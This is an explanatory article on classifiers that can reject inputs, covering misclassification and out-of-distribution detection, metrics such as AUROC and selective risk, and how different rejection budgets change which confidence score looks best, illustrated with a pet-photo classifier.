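# Rejecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs under a limited rejection budget

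## Classifiers that can decline to answer

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers answer every time, even when the answer is a poor guess. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to answer, and the input then goes to a human reviewer or stays unlabelled. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting an input. In ambiguity rejection, the input falls in a region where the classifier's learned rule is unreliable, for instance because two classes overlap there. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data.

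Suppose a website sorts pet photos with a classifier that has three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, but users can upload any photo. The classifier gets some pet photos wrong, such as a long-haired rabbit seen from behind that it labels a cat. It also gets photos of cars wrong, because none of the three classes is correct for them. The site's operators want to reject both the misclassified pet photos and the car photos, but a person has to look at every rejected photo, so they can reject only a limited number. Two measures describe how well they use those rejections: coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the average loss on the accepted inputs.

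Researchers have done most of their testing on image classifiers, with some work on text and speech. The numbers below are for images unless otherwise noted.

### From a photo to a score

A neural network turns a photo into an answer in stages. Its layers first convert the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which summarise what the network has picked up about the image. The final layer then computes one number per class from those features. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

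$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a classifier gives a photo logits of 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.5 for rabbit, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the classifier answers "cat" with low confidence. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes. With no "none of these" class, a photo of a car has its whole probability divided among cat, dog and rabbit.

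The exponential in softmax makes the probabilities sensitive to small changes in the logits. Raising the cat logit from 2 to 4, with the others unchanged, raises the probability of cat from 0.55 to 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence of neural networks to this sensitivity. When they fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

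A reject rule uses a confidence score and a threshold. A confidence score is any number computed for each input such that a higher value means more reason to accept. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the $p_i$, which is 0.55 for the photo above. The rule accepts an input when its score is at least the threshold and rejects it otherwise. With a threshold of 0.7, the site sends this photo to a reviewer.

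The score ranks the inputs, and the threshold sets how far up that ranking the rejections reach. So if the site can reject exactly 50 photos a day, it will reject the same 50 under any two scores that rank the photos identically, even if their values differ. For the same reason, noise that scores 91% can still be rejected if genuine digits score 99%, because a threshold between the two separates them.

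Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish rejectors by the information they use. A separate filter placed before the classifier uses only the input. It can measure how closely the input resembles the training data, so it is usually used only for novelty rejection. A rejector that uses the classifier's output, as MSP does, can also catch ambiguous inputs, but it is only as good as its confidence measure.

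### Inputs from inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data and has a label on the classifier's list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution and, as the term is usually used, its true label is not on the list. The rabbit misclassified as a cat is ID, and the car is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none.

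A blurry photo of a dog falls between the two, because it looks different from the training photos but "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers call such a change in appearance a covariate shift, and a change in classes a semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as ID, and so does *COOkeD* (2025), because the classifier should be able to label it. This is a convention, and Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that what counts as an outlier is highly subjective for such shifts.

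OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD, because it is a new class within the same general subject, while a house number is far-OOD. For the pet site, a fox would be near-OOD and a car would be far-OOD.

Real OOD inputs are hard to collect in advance, so researchers use images from a second dataset instead. Three old datasets are used constantly. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in 10 classes such as airplane, bird and truck, CIFAR-100 has similar pictures in 100 finer classes, and MNIST has handwritten digits. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as near-OOD and MNIST as far-OOD. The two CIFAR sets are close because both come from one larger collection of images and their subjects are related. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the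 example of bears and foxes in CIFAR-100 and dogs and cats in CIFAR-10. For a cleaner test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, that paper kept only 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, including flowers, fruits and household items.

The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD has varied between benchmarks. In the first *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets had only new classes, while far-OOD sets also had an obviously different visual style. Zhang and colleagues sort the CIFAR test sets by content in much the same way. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, they found no clear division by subject matter, so they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Far-OOD inputs on ImageNet are therefore easier to detect almost by definition.

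### AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative.

Suppose the ID photos are the positives. Four pet photos, which are ID, score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and three car photos, which are not, score 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. The first two pets score higher than all three cars, the third scores higher than two, and the last scores higher than one. The pet therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pet-car pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Treating the cars as the positives and reversing the sign of the score gives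 the same 75%.

AUROC can also measure how well a confidence score detects misclassified in-distribution (ID) inputs. Correctly classified ID inputs are the positives and misclassified ones are the negatives, so AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified input scores higher than a randomly chosen misclassified one.

AUROC compares pairs, so it doesn't depend on how common each group is. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as a reason to also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of flagged inputs that should have been flagged. On CIFAR-10, where their classifier got 5% of test images wrong, MSP separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 93%. The AUPR for finding the errors was 43%, against 5% for a random score. Both describe the same ranking, and AUPR is a useful check on AUROC when errors are rare.

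The other common metric is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR at 95% TPR. It uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of ID inputs (the positives) pass, and measures the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better. Suppose the site tests 100 pets and 40 cars. If 12 cars pass at the threshold that lets 95 pets pass, the FPR at 95% TPR is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

Unlike AUROC, this figure depends on which group is positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. The threshold must then catch 95% of the cars (38 of the 40), and the figure becomes the share of pets rejected along with them. If that means rejecting 45 of the 100 pets, the same scores on the same photos now give 45%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still treats ID inputs as the positives, so readers comparing this figure across papers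 have to check which convention each one uses.

Far-OOD inputs can be harder to detect than near-OOD inputs, despite the assumption that they are easier. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 88.0% on the near-OOD sets and 90.7% on the far-OOD sets, but on a CIFAR-100 classifier it had 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets. These are averages over three training runs, and the gap is several times the spread between runs. "Far" describes how different the images look to people, which may not match how a given score ranks them.

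### From Chow's rule to two separate literatures

The reject option came from machines that read printed characters, which sent rejected characters for a second scan or manual inspection. C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule in 1957 and worked out its consequences at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow called a rule optimal if no other rule with the same error rate rejected less. The optimal rule rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class, given the pattern, falls below a cutoff. The cutoff depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. If a correct answer has no penalty and a rejection has a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should reject whenever the top probability is under 0.9. Chow also noted that the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly.

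This result rests on two assumptions that matter later. It assumes that the true class probabilities are known, whereas a neural network only estimates them. It also assumes that every input belongs to a known class, so it doesn't cover a car shown to a pet classifier. Rejecting inputs from outside the known classes was a separate line of research well before deep learning. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues trace the name "distance rejection" to a 1993 paper.

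Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the two problems together for neural networks in 2016 by testing one score, MSP, on both. Its AUROC for telling correct from incorrect answers was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, falling as the classifiers got less accurate. It was 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photos of scenes such as landscapes and rooms, and 91% for telling CIFAR-100 images from the same photos. Results on text were more uneven. For a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper articles, MSP barely separated the articles from weblogs, with an AUROC of 61%, though Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate it.

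Most later work addressed only one of the paper's two problems. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) focuses on detecting OOD images and leaves the class predictions unchanged. Its method, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing MSP. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and ID images as the positive class, ODIN cut the FPR at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3% on one set of OOD images.

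That result did not hold in a later evaluation. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on held-out images from each OOD set they then tested it on, which a site that doesn't know what people will upload cannot do. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate OOD classes instead, and dropped some of the older test sets because their images had obvious artefacts. Under those conditions, and with a different network, ODIN did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 82.9% against MSP's 88.0% on near-OOD images, and 88.0% against 90.7% on far-OOD images.

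Meanwhile, researchers studying misclassified inputs kept using their own tests, mostly on ID images alone. By 2022, Jaeger and colleagues counted four research fields that aimed to catch a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. They named three methods with strong technical similarities that nobody had compared before. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) observe in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that even the simplest rule, rejecting an input when its top probability is below a fixed threshold, is called "Chow's rule" in one community and "the MSP baseline" in the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, still describe OOD detection and the prediction of ID errors as separate communities with their own benchmarks and algorithms.

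## How joint rejection differs from detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The photos that reach the pet site fall into three groups: pets the classifier labels correctly (correctly classified ID inputs), pets it labels wrongly (misclassified ID inputs), and anything else (OOD inputs). Researchers have defined three different tasks using these groups.

| Task | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection (no OOD inputs present) | Correctly classified ID | Misclassified ID |
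| OOD detection | All ID, whether classified correctly or not | OOD |
| Joint rejection | Correctly classified ID | Misclassified ID and OOD |

Joint rejection treats both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs as bad, because the classifier's answer is wrong for both. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) call this task selective classification in the presence of OOD data, or SCOD. They credit the idea to Kim and colleagues, who called it "unknown detection" a year earlier.

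The choice of task can change which score looks better. Suppose 100 photos arrive, 80 of pets and 20 of cars. The classifier labels 68 of the pets correctly and 12 wrongly, and the site can reject 20 photos. Score A rejects 12 cars and 8 misclassified pets. Score B rejects 16 cars and 4 correctly classified pets. B is the better OOD detector because it catches more cars and rejects fewer pets. But A leaves 12 cars or misclassified pets among the 80 accepted photos, a selective risk of 15%, while B leaves 16, a selective risk of 20%.

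In a test of OOD detection, each of the 8 pets that A rejected counts as a mistake. In joint rejection, each counts as a good use of a rejection, because the site would otherwise have published a wrong label for it.

### How better OOD detection can make joint rejection worse

Xia and Bouganis argue that this conflict is likely to arise with real scores. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A score can get better at OOD detection by moving OOD inputs further below the correctly classified ID inputs. It can also do so by moving misclassified ID inputs up, closer to the correctly classified ones and away from the OOD inputs.
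2. Moving OOD inputs down helps joint rejection too. Moving misclassified inputs up harms it, because they become harder to tell from correct ones.
3. Standard training pushes a classifier's softmax probabilities towards the true probability of each class given the input. Scores based on softmax should therefore be the best at finding ID errors.
4. Many OOD detection scores depart from softmax and use the logits or features directly. They will probably be worse at finding ID errors, even where they are better at OOD detection.

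The effect of moving misclassified inputs up follows from the definitions of the two tasks. The claim about softmax is an expectation about trained networks and could be wrong. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that softmax outputs often approximate the true probabilities poorly.

Xia and Bouganis checked the argument by comparing MSP with the energy score, which is computed from the logits:

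$$\text{energy score} = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes. The out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs were photos from iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species. The classifier misclassified 19% of the in-distribution (ID) test photos. The energy score separated the iNaturalist photos from the full set of ID photos better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) did.

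They then compared each kind of bad input with only the correctly classified ID photos. The table gives averages over five training runs. "Share accepted" is the share of bad photos that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correctly classified ones, so lower is better.

| Bad photos | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | Share accepted, MSP | Share accepted, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
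| Misclassified ID | 90.4% | 82.1% | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| iNaturalist (OOD) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% |

Energy was much worse at finding misclassified photos and about equal to MSP at separating iNaturalist photos from correctly classified ones. Its advantage in OOD detection must therefore come from the misclassified photos. A random ID photo in this test has an 81% chance of being correctly classified, so the AUROC for OOD detection breaks down as

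$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{ID, OOD}} = 0.81 \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct, OOD}} + 0.19 \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified, OOD}}$$

The two scores separate correctly classified photos from OOD photos almost equally well. Energy can therefore only do better at OOD detection by ranking misclassified photos further above the OOD photos, which is the harmful change in step 2.

Suppose 1,000 ID photos arrive along with 190 from iNaturalist, so that misclassified ID photos and OOD photos are equally common. At the rates in the table, MSP would let through about 162 photos that are misclassified or OOD, and energy would let through about 193.

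This example uses one pair of datasets, and the conflict isn't inevitable. On some other OOD sets that Xia and Bouganis tried, energy separated OOD photos from correctly classified ones better than MSP did. Their method, SIRC, is designed to get that benefit without losing MSP's ability to find errors.

FPR at 95% TPR also puts MSP at a disadvantage when the 95% is computed over all ID inputs, including misclassified ones. MSP gives many misclassified inputs low scores, so accepting 95% of ID inputs requires a lower threshold, which lets in more OOD inputs. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and eight OOD sets, all five scoring methods they tested then accepted fewer OOD inputs on average. MSP improved the most and performed about as well as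 the more advanced methods.

Liang, Peng and Sun give a more extreme example of the conflict. They ran an ImageNet classifier with 89% accuracy on a mix of ImageNet test photos and OOD photos from ImageNet-O, a set built to fool image networks. They compared ViM, a score that adds information from the features to the energy score, with the confidence margin, the gap between the two highest logits. ViM was much better at detecting OOD photos, with an AUROC of 94.4% against 76.5% and an FPR at 95% TPR of 27.9% against 81.6%. But rejecting more photos with ViM raised the selective risk on the remaining photos, while rejecting more with the confidence margin lowered it. ViM was worse at telling correct from misclassified ID photos, and it used up rejections on correct answers. Liang, Peng and Sun proposed the margin score themselves, and ImageNet-O is an unusual test set, so the size of the gap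 may not carry over to other data.

The same conflict can affect the choice of classifier. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD, but its MSP scores were worse at separating its errors on CIFAR-100 from its correct predictions. The standard network did better when they measured both abilities together.

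### Blurred photos and other hard cases

The three groups leave out inputs with a covariate shift, such as the blurred photo of a dog. Xia and Bouganis exclude these, noting that a classifier can still give a valid answer for them.

Averly and Chao include shifted inputs by ignoring where an input came from. Under their definition, a system should accept an input if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. For ordinary ID and OOD inputs, this gives the same division as joint rejection, since a classifier can't correctly label an input from a class it doesn't have. The site should accept the blurred dog photo if the classifier answers "dog" and reject it if the classifier answers "cat". Liang, Peng and Sun also want to reject only the shifted inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

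*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) had already proposed a similar definition. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right, and the ideal monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. The ideal monitor therefore depends on the model, so a fair comparison of two scores has to use the same model.

How many shifted images should be rejected depends on the classifier. Averly and Chao tested two versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, which shows objects from the ImageNet classes in other styles. The version with standard training labelled 36% of the images correctly, and the one with CLIP pre-training, which uses much more diverse data, labelled 61% correctly. Rejecting every image would discard these correct answers, while accepting every image would give an error rate of 64% with the first version and 39% with the second.

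The CLIP version also made the shift harder to detect. With an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the standard network accepted 72% of the ImageNet-R images and the CLIP network accepted 92%. The CLIP network therefore scores worse in a test that treats every shifted image as OOD, even though it classifies more of those images correctly.

Existing OOD detectors don't reliably distinguish new classes from changes in the appearance of known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven detectors on images from new classes and on altered images of known classes. None could reject a large share of the new-class images without also rejecting a large share of the altered images that the classifier got right. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) attributes such errors to detectors relying too heavily on changes in appearance, and argues that a good system should recognise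 known classes despite these changes and reject only new classes.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some changes in appearance make the classification task ill-posed, even though the classes stay the same. On the pet site, a photo might be so blurred that nobody could tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. The system should then reject the photo rather than try to generalise to it.

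In practice, the site should reject photos like this one under both views. Averly and Chao's definition makes the photo one to accept if the classifier guesses "dog" by luck, which seems wrong, but no score can identify which guesses were lucky. If the classifier guesses right on a third of such photos, accepting them all gives a selective risk of 67% on that group, so a good score should rank them low.

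A different problem arises when an OOD input gets a harmless label. Suppose the site uses its labels only to suggest search tags, and the classifier labels a fox "dog". This mistake may do little damage, and a reviewer's time would be better spent on a cat labelled "rabbit". Xia and Bouganis allow OOD inputs and ID errors to have different costs, but every accepted OOD input has the same cost whatever label it gets. A single cost works as an average, but operators who know that some wrong labels are harmless need a cost for each combination of input and label.

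Liang, Peng and Sun run into this difficulty. They say that a classifier always errs on inputs from classes it doesn't have, but an appendix says that it isn't always wrong on such inputs, so a system shouldn't reject them blindly. The two statements are compatible only if "wrong" means "not the true label" in the first and "not a usable label" in the second. Sometimes the explanation is a flaw in the test data. Xia and Bouganis dropped several OOD sets used in earlier papers because they found ID examples in them.

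Some photos also have two valid labels, such as a photo of a cat and a dog. All the definitions above compare the classifier's answer with a single true label, so if the dataset labels this photo "cat", the answer "dog" counts as an error, even though a user might be happy with either. The obvious fix is to count an answer as correct if it matches any valid label, in which case this photo is not a bad input.

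A score may still reject a photo that shows both a cat and a dog, even though either answer is right. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for rabbit. Cat and dog each get a probability of about 0.50, so a site with an MSP threshold of 0.7 rejects the photo. Its energy score is 4.70, higher than the 4.04 for a photo with logits of 4, 0 and 0, which has an MSP of 0.96. Energy gives the more useful ranking here. But a photo of one animal that could be either a cat or a dog might produce the same logits, and no score based on the logits alone could then tell the two photos apart, even though one of the two answers is wrong for the second photo.

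### When a separate OOD alarm is useful

Joint rejection picks out inputs to reject without identifying whether each one is likely to be misclassified or is out-of-distribution. An ambiguous photo of a known animal may need only a second opinion. Repeated photos of an animal the classifier has never seen may mean that the operators should collect training data and add a class, or switch the classifier off until they have. If both kinds of photo get the same low merged score, the operators can't tell from the score which response they need.

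Fixing the number of rejections can make the problem even harder to notice. Suppose the site always rejects the 50 lowest-scoring photos each day, and one day users start uploading hundreds of hamsters. The site still rejects only 50 photos, so most of the hamsters are posted as rabbits, and the operators can't tell from the rejection count that anything has changed.

Researchers give several reasons for separating the causes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes a detector for new categories, which might flag a bicycle as an unknown object, from a detector for changed conditions, which is useful at night, when the categories may all be familiar but the system is likely to make more errors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that even changes of the same general type can carry different risks and call for different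 responses. For example, removing noise from an image helps only if noise is the problem.

Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also separates monitoring of a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Input monitoring checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. Output monitoring includes estimates of uncertainty. A camera image from outside the design conditions casts doubt on every answer the system gives while it remains outside them, but one uncertain answer on an ordinary image doesn't cast doubt on the others.

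Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, as when two classes overlap, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Researchers often argue that a system should separate the two, using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs and aleatoric uncertainty to detect ambiguous ID inputs. Xia and Bouganis reply that mixing them may do no harm in joint rejection, because the system should reject both kinds of input anyway.

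That reply is right about the decision to accept or reject, but it doesn't cover what happens after that decision. Causes also match responses less closely than the argument for separate alarms implies. For example, a classifier may mislabel a rare dog breed because it saw too few examples in training. Collecting more data would help, even though the photo is in-distribution.

Separate alarms are useful when the two kinds of bad input need different responses and the system has to choose one before a person looks. An aircraft on approach can't wait for a reviewer to decide whether the camera image is unusual or just unclear. The pet site can wait for a reviewer, who will recognise a hamster at a glance, so if the same person handles every rejected photo, a "probably OOD" label adds little to the review of each one.

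Even the pet site might want to monitor all its photos for OOD inputs. Reviewers see only rejected photos, so they never see the hamsters that the classifier confidently labels as rabbits. An OOD score computed for every photo could reveal a rise in unfamiliar inputs, provided it doesn't also rate those hamsters as familiar. The operators could use the score to decide when to collect data, but not which photos to reject.

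For that purpose, the usual test of OOD detection is appropriate. If a misclassified cat sets off the alarm for new animals, that is a false alarm and should count against the score. MSP is a poor choice here because it tends to give low values to both misclassified and OOD inputs. However, a good OOD alarm can't replace a check for errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which also deals with vision-based landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors, since a model can succeed on some OOD inputs and fail on some ID ones.

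A system can reject both kinds of input and still record why it rejected each one. Li and colleagues describe a system that first checks whether an input is in-distribution and then whether its predicted label can be trusted, with a separate score and threshold for each check. It accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds, and the score that fails gives a likely reason for the rejection.

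*Unified Classification and Rejection* (Cheng, Zhang and Liu, 2023) uses a single classifier whose output also shows why an input was rejected. Its example is a diagnosis system used on both patients with diseases that weren't in its training data and patients with known diseases that it misdiagnoses. The classifier produces a probability for each known class and one for "none of these". If the "none of these" probability is high, the patient may need tests for other diseases. If two known diseases have similar probabilities, a second doctor can review the same results. Either way, the case goes to a doctor and takes up some of the limited time for review.

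## What a rejection budget limits

Suppose the pet site receives 10,000 photos in a day, of which 8,000 show pets (ID inputs) and 2,000 are OOD. The classifier labels 6,400 of the pet photos (80%) correctly. The 1,600 misclassified pet photos and the 2,000 OOD photos make 3,600 bad photos. The reviewers can look at 1,000 photos a day, so the rejection budget is 10% of all inputs.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

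Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the site accepts input $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, define the two basic quantities as

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(x)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

If every bad input has a loss of 1 and every correctly classified input has a loss of 0, selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that are bad. When the site accepts everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 36%.

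With a 10% budget, the site accepts 9,000 photos. A perfect ranking puts every bad photo below every good one, so all 1,000 rejected photos are bad. That leaves 2,600 bad photos among the 9,000, a selective risk of 28.9%. Random rejection removes about 360 bad photos and 640 good ones, and the risk stays at 36%. Any score that does better than chance gives a risk between 28.9% and 36% at this budget. Rejecting 90 more bad photos in place of good ones lowers the risk by one percentage point.

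The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) treats this curve as the complete performance profile of a classifier that can reject. These are some points on the curves for the pet site, with coverage counted over all inputs:

| Photos rejected | Coverage | Risk, random rejection | Risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
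| 0 | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 36% | 28.9% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 36% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 36% | 8.6% |
| 3,600 | 64% | 36% | 0% |

Summary measures such as AURC average over the whole curve, but a site with a fixed budget works at one point on it.

Operators can use the curve to find the lowest risk at a fixed coverage, which Pugnana and colleagues call the bounded-abstention model, or the highest coverage at a fixed risk, the bounded-improvement model. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes the second approach, with an algorithm that keeps selective risk below a chosen level with high confidence. But a limit on risk doesn't limit rejections. Even with a perfect ranking, the pet site would need to reject at least 2,000 photos, twice what its reviewers can handle, to reach a selective risk of 20%.

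Papers also differ in which accepted inputs they count. Xia and Bouganis compute selective risk over all accepted inputs, ID and OOD. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) compute it over accepted ID inputs only and measure the share of OOD inputs accepted separately. Suppose the site rejects 500 misclassified pets and 500 OOD photos. Its selective risk is 2,600 out of 9,000, or 28.9%, by the first definition, and 1,100 out of 7,500, or 14.7%, by the second, which leaves out the 1,500 accepted OOD photos.

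The effect of weighting the two kinds of error also depends on whether they are measured as rates or counts. Narasimhan and colleagues state their objective as a weighted sum of two rates, the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies and the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. With equal weights, one accepted OOD photo on the pet site counts as much as four accepted misclassified pets, because the site has four times as many ID photos as OOD photos. In their experiments, they count individual errors instead, so the weights apply to each error directly.

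### Four kinds of limit

"Budget" can refer to several different limits, and the same percentage means something different under each.

| Limit | Example | What it allows on the pet site |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on all rejections | Reject at most 10% of all inputs | 1,000 rejections |
| Minimum share of ID inputs accepted | Accept at least 95% of ID inputs | 400 ID rejections and any number of OOD rejections |
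| Minimum share of correctly classified inputs accepted | Accept at least 95% of these | 320 rejections of correct answers and any number of bad inputs |
| Price per rejection | Reject if answering would cost more than rejecting | Any number of rejections |

Narasimhan and colleagues cap total rejections, which they consider more intuitive for a practitioner to constrain. This is the only limit in the table that directly controls how many photos the reviewers see.

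Franc and colleagues (2024) instead require the system to accept a minimum share of ID inputs. Misclassified pets count towards this share, so rejecting one uses up as much of the rejection allowance as rejecting a correctly classified pet.

Xia and Bouganis apply the minimum only to correctly classified ID inputs, so rejecting a misclassified pet doesn't use any of the rejection budget. They point out that this measure doesn't account for the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that got only one input right would have a perfect result if that input had the highest score. Accepting 95% of correct answers keeps 6,080 of them on the pet site, but would keep only 3,800 if the classifier were 50% accurate. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing scores on one classifier, but not for comparing classifiers.

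A penalty per rejection does not set the number of rejections. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) assigns a penalty to each of four outcomes: a wrong label on an ID input, a rejected ID input, an accepted OOD input and a rejected OOD input. The best rule minimises the expected total penalty. Separate penalties for the two kinds of rejection are useful when one does more harm. For example, rejecting an ID cat photo takes up a reviewer's time and makes the owner wait, while rejecting an OOD car photo may only take up the reviewer's time.

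Suppose every published bad label carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection carries a penalty of 0.4. Rejecting a photo is then worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of being bad. If the site could identify every bad photo with certainty, it would reject all 3,600, far more than its reviewers could check. A penalty per rejection suits a site that can pay for extra reviewing by the hour, and a cap on rejections suits one with a fixed number of staff.

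Errors and rejections are also hard to weigh against each other because, as Franc and colleagues note, they are often measured in different physical units. For example, a system that guesses people's ages makes errors measured in years, so someone would have to decide how many years of error are worth a minute of a reviewer's time.

A cap on rejections and a penalty for each rejection are closely related when the traffic is stable. To meet a cap, Narasimhan and colleagues build rules for a range of penalties and choose the best one that stays within the budget. But if more bad photos arrive, a fixed penalty leads to more rejections, while a fixed cap leads to more bad photos on the site.

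Operators can also combine limits, such as a minimum share of ID inputs accepted and a maximum share of OOD inputs accepted, which Franc and colleagues consider in a 2023 paper. A given score may be unable to meet both. When they required at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs to be accepted in a test on synthetic data, one of the three single scores they tried failed at every threshold.

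### Why accepting 95% of ID inputs doesn't cap the workload

Many OOD detection results use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is easy to assume that such a system sends 5% of its traffic to reviewers, but the 5% covers only ID inputs. If $\pi$ is the OOD share, the total is

$$\text{share rejected} = (1 - \pi) \times \text{share of ID rejected} + \pi \times \text{share of OOD rejected}$$

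Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. The reviewers' workload then depends heavily on what people upload:

| OOD share | ID photos rejected | OOD photos rejected | Share of all 10,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | 400 | 1,200 | 16% |
| 50% | 250 | 3,000 | 32.5% |

Better OOD detection increases this workload. If a new score rejects 90% of OOD photos at the same ID rejection rate, the site with a 20% OOD share has 2,200 photos to review instead of 1,600. The new score leaves fewer bad photos on the site, but part of the improvement comes from rejecting more photos. A site with a fixed number of reviewers needs to know how the two scores compare when each rejects 1,000 photos.

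The same problem arises with a requirement to accept a minimum share of correctly classified inputs. Suppose the pet site accepts 95% of correctly classified photos, and MSP and energy let bad photos through at the rates Xia and Bouganis measured with iNaturalist as the OOD set. MSP would then reject about 2,420 of the site's 10,000 photos, and energy about 2,170. MSP would have a lower selective risk, 19.8% compared with 22.4% for energy, but it would reject about 250 more photos. With either score, the number of rejections would be more than twice what the reviewers can handle.

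There is still a good case for a limit based on ID inputs, because operators usually don't know what share of inputs is OOD, and that share often changes over time. Franc and colleagues (2024) point out that the OOD share doesn't affect the share of ID inputs accepted, the share of OOD inputs accepted or the selective risk on ID inputs. The best rule under their limit therefore stays the same when the OOD share changes, while the best rule under a cap on all rejections can change. They consider both limits well-defined and say the choice depends on the application.

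A limit on ID rejections also protects people who use the service as intended. The pet site could promise to hold at most 5% of pet photos for review. If hundreds of car photos arrive one afternoon, the decision on each pet photo stays the same because the threshold is fixed.

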